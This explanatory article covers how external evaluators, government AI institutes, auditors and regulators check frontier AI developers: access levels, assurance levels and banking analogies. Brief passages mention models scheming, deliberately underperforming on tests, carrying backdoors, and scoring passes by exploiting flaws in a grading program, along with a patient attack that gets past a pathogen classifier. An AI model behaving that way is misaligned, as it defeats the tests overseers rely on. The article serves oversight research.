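# External evaluators, safety institutes and regulators as extra lines of defense for AI developers

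## What are lines of defense, and who stands outside them at an AI company?

"Lines of defense" is a corporate risk management term for dividing the work of handling risk so that the people who take a risk are not the only ones who judge whether it is too big. Usually, the first line takes and manages the risk, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, checks the whole arrangement and reports to the board of directors. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, which revised it in 2020 and again in July 2026.

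Nonprofits that test models before release, government institutes, auditing firms and regulators now also have a say about risk at the companies that build the most capable AI models. All of them are outside the three lines. Some authors writing about banks count such outsiders as a fourth line. For AI developers, whose internal lines are often hard to make out, "outer line" is the plainer name.

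### One release decision, seen from each line

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and hopes to release it in three weeks.

The researchers and product managers who built the model are the first line. They test it for dangerous capabilities, for example by asking it to guide an untrained person through laboratory work with a pathogen. If it does this better than the last model did, they train it to refuse, add a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones), test again, and write a memo arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also own that risk, so if a safeguard fails after release, they have to fix it and answer for the failure.

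Risk and compliance staff, the second line, read the memo and challenge it. They ask whether the testers pushed hard for dangerous answers or stopped at the first refusal, whether anyone has attacked the classifier the way a determined misuser would, and whether the model is over the published threshold above which the company promised stronger security. They can also help the researchers, since they may have written the test protocol and probably know the law better.

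Internal audit, the third line, mostly examines how the company reached its view of the model, rather than the model itself. An auditor might ask whether the risk staff saw the raw test results or only the memo, whether anyone waived a required test, and whether that person had the authority to do so. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider having internal auditors also examine the model tests themselves and the security systems around the model. They rate the model-level work as the most expensive kind and the most disruptive to a release.

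The board sets the amount of risk the company will accept, delegates the release decision to management, and then must find out whether management stayed within that limit. According to a companion paper to *The Three Lines Model*, the IIA's 2020 revision, this is hard because directors meet a few times a year, have other jobs, and rarely see the work firsthand. They can ask management, but management is reporting on itself. So the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan, and meets the auditors without management present.

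All the roles operate at once, and the IIA warns against reading them as a sequence, though describing them in this order may suggest one. Risk staff may have argued about the tests before training finished, and internal audit may have reviewed the release procedure months before this model existed.

It is hard to judge from outside how closely AI developers match this picture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies that AI companies publish, and credits only the policy of G42, an Emirati technology group, with mentioning independent internal audits. G42 got only a quarter of the marks on that item, because its audits would check whether it complies with its own policy but might not check whether the policy covers the right risks. It scored zero on having a central risk function. A company may have a department that its policy doesn't mention,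 so these scores are weak evidence of what companies do, though better evidence of what they are willing to promise.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Companies that sign it must assign roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These roles map fairly neatly onto the board and the first, second and third lines of defense. Gomez and colleagues read the Code as letting the company choose who does the assurance, as long as the results reach the board or an equivalent body.

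### Where the IIA puts outsiders

The 2020 revision dropped "defense" from the title because the IIA had come to think the word too narrow for internal auditors, who also advise and look ahead. The revision also redefined the lines as roles rather than boxes on an organization chart, so one team or even one person might combine them.

That flexibility makes some staff hard to assign to a line. Norman Marks, a writer on governance and risk, asks in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* (2026) where to put information security staff, who both run controls and advise on them. Safety researchers at an AI developer raise the same difficulty when they build a safeguard and then test it. A company with three lines on paper can have only one or two independent checks on a problem.

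The IIA is stricter about independence than its loosely defined lines suggest. It says second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A chief risk officer with direct access to the board is still part of management. Internal audit counts as independent only while it stays out of management's work. If the head of internal audit also takes over compliance, internal audit can no longer provide assurance on compliance, and the IIA wants the board to get that assurance from a qualified third party instead.

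The IIA includes some outsiders in its model, under the name external assurance providers. It draws them as a separate bar beside the boxes for the board, management and internal audit, but does not give them a line. Their role is to satisfy laws and regulators that protect people with a stake in the company, and to supplement inside assurance when management or the board asks for it. The companion paper describes the model as focusing "primarily inside an organization", and the diagram has no box for regulators. A later edition by the IIA lists regulatory agencies among a company's stakeholders, next to employees, customers and the public.

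The omission seems less odd given the scheme's original purpose. Marks reports that IIA leaders told him in 2013 that they meant it to explain internal audit and its relations with management and other assurance providers. They did not intend it as a blueprint for running a company, though some companies adopted it as one.

The IIA replaced the older paper with a new one on July 8, 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the new paper keeps the core structure but puts more emphasis on coordination, including with external assurance providers. One of the profession's standards, quoted in the IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), already requires the head of internal audit to coordinate with outside providers and consider relying on their work.

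In the release example, internal audit might rely on an outside laboratory's test report as its evidence about the model instead of commissioning its own tests. This saves time, but the board may then hear the same result from both the laboratory and internal audit and mistake it for two separate results.

The outer line consists of bodies that form their own view of the model or the company and stand apart from its internal chain of reporting. Using outside staff is not enough to create one. Gomez and colleagues note that a company can hand its whole internal audit function to an outside firm. That firm would still be doing third-line work, on a plan the board approved. The boundary can be unclear, especially where the company has hired the outsider.

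### Who the outsiders are

External evaluators are the outsiders AI developers know best. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests models for dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to act on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developer. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Transluce, a nonprofit, researches ways to examine AI systems.

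External evaluators' access usually depends on an agreement with the developer. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days for testing, but SecureBio ended up with four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An evaluator can complain in its report or decline the work, but it cannot order the developer to wait. Accenture's new arrangement at Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access, which lets them see more but doesn't give them authority to order the company to act.

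Government institutes have state backing but mostly lack legal powers of their own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing by the two institutes before release found safety issues that developers then addressed. Tests without legal force can therefore change a product, at least when the developer is willing to act on the results.

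External auditors check a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and give an opinion. Such audits are routine for company accounts and fairly common for information security, where AI developers hold certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. Audits for catastrophic risk are still rare. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covers a developer's overall governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. G42 has promised annual external audits of its compliance with its framework.

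Regulators are the only outsiders in this group who can normally compel developers to act. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories of the Code of Practice must give the office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. Some US states, including California and New York, have passed their own laws for frontier developers.

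| Outsider | Who pays it | What gives it access | Can it compel? | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluator (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce) | Varies; METR takes no fees from developers but gets free use of models | Agreement with the developer | No | The developer, and often the public |
| Government institute (UK AISI, CAISI) | Taxpayers | Usually agreement with the developer | Usually not | Its government and the developer |
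| External auditor | Usually the company under audit | Contract, sometimes because a law or customer demands an audit | No, but it can withhold a clean opinion | The company's board, and readers of any published opinion |
| Regulator (EU AI Office, US state authorities) | Taxpayers | Law | Yes, within its legal powers | Its government or legislature; courts can review its decisions |

The payment column doesn't capture every form of dependence, because an evaluator that refuses all fees can still rely on the developer for access to the models it studies. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free use of models and access to unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

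### Testing a model, auditing a company, supervising it

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document with voluntary safety commitments. According to NPR, one commitment was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. That wording allows quite different kinds of assessment, because auditors and evaluators ordinarily do different work.

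In the earlier example of the model three weeks from release, an external evaluator gets access and spends its few days trying to extract the pathogen instructions. It reports that the classifier blocks simple requests but fails against a longer, more patient attack. This finding is about one model, tested under specific conditions in a given week.

An external auditor reads the company's release policy, interviews staff, and checks the records. The auditor finds that the policy required a test by people outside the product team and that a vice president waived the test. Even if the model is safe, the company broke its own rule and may do so again with the next model.

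A supervisor's relationship with the company continues after a report is finished. The supervisor can ask for the risk assessment before release and for incident reports afterwards. Where the law allows, it can also require changes or impose penalties.

Testing the model is not enough, because drawing conclusions about a whole organization from one component is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A model can pass every test at a company whose security would let a thief copy it, or whose staff already use a more dangerous model internally. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and conclude from flawless committee minutes that the classifier works.

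Gomez and colleagues also say that assurance about a model goes out of date quickly, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards, while assurance about governance lasts longer, because committees and reporting lines seldom change. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly audit might still describe the company reasonably well, but a yearly model test would miss most of the models.

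An audit also needs an agreed standard, because the auditor has to judge whether the company's practices are adequate. A test doesn't need one, since an evaluator can learn something useful just by attacking the classifier and recording what happens. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing works only if meaningful standards exist and companies have strong reasons to meet them. They also sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust from the company, and place the best current AI practice at the lowest level.

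The vocabulary is not settled. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or the organization behind it, so in their scheme an audit includes evaluations. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an examination of what a system does and "assurance" for one that also covers the process that produced it. When a developer announces that outsiders have audited its model, it helps to ask which definition the developer is using.

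### Two questions about any outsider

The case for an outer line of defense depends first on whether an outsider adds protection that is independent of what the company already has. Suppose the company's tests miss one dangerous capability in ten, and outside tests also miss one in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. If both teams use the same questions and the same weak methods for drawing out what the model can do, they will tend to miss the same things, and the share that gets past both stays close to one in ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Counting the lines on a diagram does little to show whether they share one.

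An outsider's presence may also change how insiders behave. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier, which would make the outsider useful before it tested anything. But expecting a review could also make developers less careful. For example, a product manager with three weeks left before a deadline may decide that the team can skip its own last round of attacks on the classifier because a government institute will test the model next week.

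## What do proposals for an outer line of defense say?

The most fully developed case for counting outsiders as a line of defense comes from banking. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) proposed making external auditors and supervisors, both long established in banking, a fourth line. The Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with bank supervisors, published the paper, but the views are Arndorfer and Minto's own and not official policy.

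### Why banks might need a fourth line

After the financial crisis of 2007–09 and a run of trading scandals at banks that formally had three lines of defense, Arndorfer and Minto found weaknesses in all three.

Traders were the first line of defense, but they were paid for making profits, so controlling risk carefully could cost them money. At the Swiss bank UBS, the investment banking division built up a large position in securities backed by US mortgages, while the general reports to top management understated the exposure.

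Risk staff, in the second line, usually reported formally to the board but dealt with senior management day to day, and they could come to share the attitudes of the people they checked. They also earned less than the traders and often lacked the skill to challenge them. At Société Générale in France, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk staff opened several inquiries into irregularities, but he lied to them and nobody pursued the inquiries far enough.

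Internal auditors, in the third line, decide what to examine from their own yearly risk assessment, so if that assessment is bad, they examine the wrong things. At UBS, they examined the right trading desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but took months to finish the report.

A fourth line wouldn't obviously fix all of this. It does nothing directly about traders' pay, for which the authors suggest an internal remedy, a small bonus that the bank pays only if the trader has met a control target. They argue for a fourth line mainly because, even with better incentives inside the bank, the people running its controls would still lack material facts about its risks. Banks already had external auditors and supervisors before the crisis, but the two groups talked too little to each other, so the proposal is mostly about connecting them.

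The UBS case fits this argument best, because a supervisor in regular contact with internal audit might have heard about the weak controls while the report was still a draft. The Kerviel case fits less well. The staff who had the warning signs believed his false explanations, and with a better channel to the supervisor they might have passed those explanations on.

### How information would flow

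The plan is a triangle, with internal audit, the external auditor and the supervisor at its corners.

The external auditor tests some of the bank's controls while auditing its accounts, and can share findings that the supervisor lacks the staff to gather. The supervisor can in turn share what it knows about the bank's compliance with financial rules, which may affect what the accounts should show. The relationship is unequal, because the supervisor has to judge whether the external audit is adequate and may set its scope and standards.

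Some countries require banks' external auditors to report serious matters to the supervisor. Arndorfer and Minto think this works only with a safe harbour, which is legal protection against lawsuits over the disclosure of confidential information. Without one, the auditor may have to send the warning through the bank's management or get permission from management and the board first.

The four-line model would most change the relationship between supervisors and internal audit. Supervisors already assess the quality of internal audit, so information mostly flows one way. Under the model, supervisors would receive as much information as if they were part of the bank's internal structure, and would share what they know about risks in return. The paper cites psychological research which found that people disclose more to those who they trust and who also disclose things to them. It calls for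 the same legal protection for internal auditors and says the model would fail without it, because internal auditors would keep quiet.

Internal and external auditors would exchange reports and coordinate their testing programmes to avoid duplicating work. In some countries, the external auditor may use internal auditors' work as evidence but has to review it closely.

The paper also describes three-way meetings between the external auditor, the supervisor and the chair of the board's audit committee. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has encouraged such meetings at systemically important banks. Internal audit does not attend them. In other work, the paper proposes that internal audit take an equal part with the external auditor and the supervisor, with all three setting the scope of reviews together, sharing their methods and discussing critical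 action plans.

A survey that Arndorfer and Minto cite found that 70% of supervisors had access to audit information but only 50% reviewed it as part of their regular inspections. The same problem applies to AI developers, because giving an outsider access to their files does not ensure that anyone reads them.

### What the AI proposals give to outsiders

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies the IIA's model to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its sample organization chart includes outsiders but does not make them a separate line of defense, and they are involved mostly by invitation. Internal audit might commission an external audit of a model, its impact or the company's governance, or hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its flaws, to check whether the first two lines missed anything.

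Schuett thinks external auditors can't take over internal audit's job of giving the board independent information. They may lack important context, the company may not want to show them sensitive material such as ongoing research, and their audits usually assess the company at a single point in time. He therefore recommends external audit as a complement to internal audit.

Regulators and government institutes have no role in his version of the model. He treats regulation as law that the first line must obey, and regulators as people a well-organized company might impress. This is probably due partly to timing, since the journal accepted the article in October 2023, around when the UK set up its institute. But he also carried the omission over from the IIA's diagram.

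*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, gives the fullest account of what outsiders might do at an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. The second part matters because a company could make only trivial claims, for example that it thought about safety before releasing a system. Both parts depend on deep access to non-public information, so trying to break a public chatbot doesn't count as an audit.

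The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would apply to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, whether or not it favors the company. For example, an auditor could reach high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

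For the developer with a model three weeks from release, an AAL-1 (limited assurance) auditor would test several versions of the model with the safety classifiers on and off, read the documents the company provides, and talk to key staff, largely taking their word. The auditor could report that a few weeks of testing found no reliable help with making a pathogen. But it could miss an ability that appears only with sophisticated prompting, and it couldn't tell whether staff follow the written release policy.

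An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company reported only favorable results, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor also reads release checklists and decision records, and checks the company's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The auditor might well catch a vice president who waived a required test, if that decision was in the sample, but could still miss a second model that the company never mentioned.

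At AAL-3, high assurance, the auditors stay for years and may examine any system, process or decision. They follow major decisions as the company makes them. They also compare records of computing power with the training runs the company has declared, to reveal any large secret run. A company could still fool them by compromising the monitoring equipment.

At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume that a well-resourced company may be trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams use tamper-evident logs, inspect chips, visit sites unannounced and offer bounties to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. The approach is based partly on arms control, and the paper suggests that such audits might one day verify an AI safety agreement between the US and China.

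| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; a limited set of internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already; early pilots done |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
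| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models; all relevant staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | AAL-3 access plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal describes the costs as very uncertain, and its dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so these audits are mainly good at catching mistakes and sloppiness.

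Brundage and colleagues say that auditing complements internal safety work and external regulation. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. Private auditors would do most of the examining, because public agencies struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Another reason is that Brundage and colleagues don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI.

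They agree with Schuett that a company needs both internal and external review, but for nearly opposite reasons. Schuett worries about how little outsiders can see, while they worry that internal audit, whatever its reporting line, isn't independent enough for people outside the company to trust its findings.

### Is an outsider a line at all?

There are several objections to calling outsiders a line of defense, some stronger than others. Outsiders answer to someone other than the board, see less than insiders do, get involved later and can't manage the risk.

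Outsiders answer to someone other than the company, and whether this matters depends on what the lines of defense are for. If they exist to keep a company within the risk its board has accepted, a supervisor fits badly, because it works for the public and may want the company to take less risk than the board does. Arndorfer and Minto count this in the supervisor's favor, since regulation protects people who have no private means of protecting themselves. Their argument seems even stronger for AI. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the developer, and a board that looks only at the company's own losses could accept too much risk. An outsider who answers to someone else is useful in such cases, but the board can't assume that the outsider has checked everything the board cares about.

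Schuett's complaints about context, secrecy and snapshots largely apply to an AAL-1 audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a remedy for each: interviews with staff, secure rooms or monitored devices for sensitive material, and automated monitoring between the main reviews. A certificate would also lapse or drop in grade when the system changed materially. But full versions of these remedies belong to AAL-3, which its authors considered very difficult at the time of writing. Until audits reach that level, outsiders will usually see less than insiders.

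The objection that outsiders act too late is weaker, because it applies to internal audit too. Schuett notes that people in other industries often see internal audit as intervening too late, and the delayed UBS report is an example. External reviews can also happen sooner than a yearly audit would, since Brundage and colleagues propose that training runs, releases and serious incidents each trigger a review.

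A line of defense is better defined by what it can make happen after finding a problem than by whether it manages the risk, since internal audit doesn't manage risk either. Internal audit can go to a board that has the power to replace the chief executive, and a bank supervisor can order the bank to act. An external evaluator at an AI developer can usually do neither, so calling it a "line" overstates its role.

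Arndorfer and Minto want banking supervisors to be able to demand any information that internal or external auditors hold. Government institutes usually have no such power, which limits how well the banking model transfers to AI. A developer could set up the same three-way arrangement with an institute and an external evaluator without anyone in it having the power to demand information.

Another criticism is that extra lines make a company harder to run. Schuett cites Davies and Zhivitskaya, who wrote in 2018 about the three lines in finance. They argued that adding more would over-complicate the model and that firms and regulators didn't want structural changes. That reluctance is weak evidence about whether an extra line would improve safety. Their more serious warning is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". They raised it against the three-line model itself,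 and a fourth group could make the problem worse. Arndorfer and Minto rely mainly on a clear division of responsibilities to prevent this.

Other authors have proposed more than four lines of defense. In 2021, Vousinas proposed five for financial institutions. This scheme is different from Leech and Hanlon's similarly named "five lines of assurance". Schuett lists the latter among the alternatives to the original model, but doubts that these alternatives improve on it.

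There isn't enough evidence to determine how many lines of defense are best. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether even the three-line model reduces risk, although 75% of the internal auditors in a large 2015 survey said their organizations followed it. Arndorfer and Minto found no studies that directly addressed a four-line model. The arguments here for and against adding lines all rest on individual cases and plausible reasoning.

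### What closer contact costs

An outsider who wants to know more has to work more closely with the company, and may become less independent as a result. Arndorfer and Minto admit that a supervisor with a role in a bank's control system might begin to influence the bank's strategy and then lose objectivity.

For example, suppose a supervisor and a bank's internal auditors agree in January that the audit of a trading desk can wait until next year. In September the desk loses a large sum. The supervisor then has to judge the quality of an audit plan that it helped to write.

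The proposal would divide the supervisor's staff into two teams, one to assess internal audit and the other to work with it as a partner. The proposal also includes rules about who may share which information with whom, along with the safe harbours.

Separate teams would help, though both would still belong to an agency that looks bad if the joint plan fails. Safe harbours make auditors more willing to talk to the supervisor, but don't keep the supervisor independent afterward. Setting the scope of reviews jointly may make things worse, because no reviewer will cover anything the plan leaves out.

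AI auditing has a similar problem. Many countries limit how long an external auditor may serve the same bank, because long and close contact reduces objectivity. AAL-3, by contrast, depends on a lead auditor that stays for years. Brundage and colleagues would tighten the independence rules at that level, use more than one auditor, and have someone other than the developer pay. These measures address financial dependence better than they address familiarity. After several years at a company, a lead auditor may find it awkward to condemn a practice it has accepted from the start.

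### Who answers when everyone misses the danger?

Arndorfer and Minto acknowledge that auditors and supervisors remain formally outside the bank, but want them to be "an inherent part of the internal control and risk monitoring systems". The AI proposals instead treat outsiders as a check on the company's control system. Schuett sees them mainly as a resource for internal audit and the board, while *Frontier AI Auditing* has them verify the company's claims for the benefit of customers, insurers, governments and the public as well.

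Suppose the pathogen classifier fails a month after release, and nobody inside or outside the company had seen the weakness. If the outsider's role was to check the company's work, responsibility is fairly clear. The product team owned the risk, and management and the board answer for the release. The auditor answers only for whether its work justified its opinion at the stated level. An AAL-1 auditor who said plainly that it had relied on the company's word isn't at fault for believing a lie, unless the lie was obvious.

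Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing: many people think a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors claim much less. Stating the assurance level on every report is meant to narrow that gap for AI.

When an outside supervisor is part of a company's control system, it is harder to decide who is responsible for a failure. The company could say that the supervisor had the same information, helped choose what to examine and gave no warning. The supervisor could reply that it doesn't run the company. Arndorfer and Minto discuss who needs protection after disclosing confidential information, but not who should be held responsible for a danger that all the lines missed.

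Brundage and colleagues propose that when several firms share an audit, a lead auditor should take responsibility for all of it. They argue that auditors also need some legal protection, because they are far smaller than the developers and fear of lawsuits could keep them away from the riskiest systems. The protection would cover only good-faith work that follows established best practice, and it must not leave both the developer and the auditor free of liability. They also warn against giving developers a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit, which would let a company escape responsibility for its own product.

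## What do outside evaluators and government institutes test, and with what access?

How much outside testers can learn about a model before its release depends on which version they get, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

### One test, from contract to publication

In the earlier example, a developer's model is three weeks from release and may help people make pathogens. The developer asks an external evaluator to test it.

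Outside evaluators begin by signing a contract, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's agreements with them. Evaluators sign a nondisclosure agreement, and anything an unreleased model produces is confidential. They may use their work in noncommercial research, but OpenAI must first approve any publication in writing. OpenAI offers to pay every evaluator and says that payment never depends on the results.

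The government institute CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the center since 2024 and renegotiated their terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, which helps when the test questions are secret.

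The developer decides which version of the model to hand over. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models it intends for the public. For some questions it also supplies a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, however harmful. An evaluator studying pathogen risks would want both. The helpful-only model shows what information the underlying system can provide, and the finished product, with its classifier running, shows how much of that a misuser could obtain. If an evaluator has only the finished product and it refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or the safeguard is blocking the answer. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguard.

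Evaluators also need time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but evaluators often get much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had only four days with Astra. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly run tests they already have. They usually can't design new ones, build software that lets the model use tools well, or repeat a test that went wrong.

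An evaluator's work depends on what the developer wants from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between checking the developer's own tests, applying independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. An evaluator that reruns a developer's test can find a scoring error or show that a small change in wording alters the result, but independent methods are more likely to reveal a danger the developer never tested for.

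Sometimes outsiders can't run the tests themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few organizations outside the large developers have the equipment for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others.

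For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate how much its guidance would help a novice. The ratings rely on judgment rather than measurement, but an expert may notice when a fluent answer leaves out the hardest laboratory step.

When the evaluator in our example reports its patient attack on the pathogen classifier, the developer retrains the classifier and sends it back for retesting. If the retrained version arrives two days before release, the evaluator may have time to check that the original attack no longer works, but not whether a slightly different one would succeed.

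After release, the developer usually summarizes the results in a system card, a public document about a model's abilities and risks. The evaluator may publish a longer report once the developer has reviewed it. One of OpenAI's excerpted agreements lifts confidentiality from researchers' results on the public version of a model, but not from their results on unreleased versions. An evaluator under those terms could describe how the public product refuses a request, but would need OpenAI's permission to describe what the helpful-only version answered.

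### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make clearer how much access an evaluator had. These levels differ from the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers with several versions of the model, safeguards on or off; basic information about its training and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Whether a basic search finds dangerous abilities or obvious weaknesses | Someone could misuse an unguarded version, though the developer's secrets are fairly safe |
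| AL2 | AL1, plus the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's data, see the probability of each word, and study the company's test methods; at least 20 business days | A better estimate of the most the model can do and of how safeguards withstand an informed attacker | Results could reveal the model's size or design; attack methods could leak |
| AL3 | AL2, plus a full view of the model's internal calculations, the classifiers themselves and complete internal test reports; more than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate picture, including hidden abilities and whether the company's own results hold up | An evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model; trade secrets and safety data could leak |

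AL1 is called "black-box" access because the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. The evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This access is often enough to prove that a danger exists, since one working pathogen protocol from the model is sufficient proof.

Showing that a danger is absent is much harder. Suppose the evaluator asks for a protocol 300 times and every attempt fails. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the success rate for similar attempts is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, someone who tries a thousand times should expect about ten successes. The calculation also doesn't cover kinds of attack that the evaluator didn't try.

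AL2, or "grey-box" access, helps with both problems. The evaluator sees log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, and can use them to measure how close the model came to a dangerous answer it didn't give. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). If a little training brings out a dangerous skill, the model probably already had the skill but refused to use it.

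At AL3, or "white-box" access, the evaluator can watch the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. The evaluator can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would change its output. With these tools, an evaluator may be able to detect that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, or find harmful behavior that ordinary questions never trigger. The evidence for this comes from research on open models. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

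The security risks depend partly on how the developer gives access. An evaluator can do much of this work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can also issue accounts that expire, log every file an evaluator opens, or restrict the most sensitive documents to on-site reading. An evaluator who works for several developers may still carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

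Charnock and colleagues think that frontier companies can provide AL2 access and that doing so is unlikely to pose significant security risks. They support this mainly by pointing to safeguards used in other industries, and give no figures for how often evaluators leak information. Their case seems strongest for log-probabilities and test methods, which other companies have shared before. Unrestricted fine-tuning produces a more dangerous model and a record of how to make one, so it needs tighter security.

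They match the levels to the Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. They read the Code as making AL1 the minimum for companies that sign, though they accept that others may read it differently. By this standard, the one-week tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too short to meet even the lowest level.

Extensive access of one kind can't fully make up for poor access of another. An evaluator who can only ask a model questions might never find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), even with the full training data to read. Likewise, a team with only four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test reports.

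### When the evaluator has to take the developer's word

Even at AL1, the developer is supposed to tell the evaluator about its own test results, but it may give only yes-or-no assertions that the evaluator cannot confirm.

METR used an "assurance checklist" of this kind when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI answered questions about things METR couldn't check itself. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results.

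That answer mattered because METR's tests might not have brought out the model's full abilities. If OpenAI's researchers had seen GPT-5 do much harder work, METR's measurement would have been too low, and METR might not have been able to tell from its own data. The attestation fills this gap if it is true. It also makes concealment harder, since staff must give a definite answer to a specific question and could later have to explain a false one. But the checklist does little to catch honest mistakes. If OpenAI's researchers had also failed to bring out a dangerous ability, they could have truthfully reported that they had seen nothing to contradict METR's results. An evaluator with AL3 access could read the full internal reports and look for such mistakes itself.

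An evaluator's own numbers can also be less reliable than they look. METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

To draw the curve, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes five properly, fails two, and gets a passing score on the other three by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 80% if the exploits count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and about 71% if the evaluator excludes those three attempts.

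Scoring choices strongly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, for which METR reported three incompatible time horizons. A board member who saw only one of them would think the measurement was more precise than it is, and a developer who wanted to release the model would prefer the one that best supported release. The results are still useful if the evaluator publishes all three and explains the scoring, because readers can then see how uncertain the measurement is.

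### What the institutes found, and what OpenAI fixed

The most detailed public accounts of what government institutes have found come from the companies they tested. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects from the summer of 2025.

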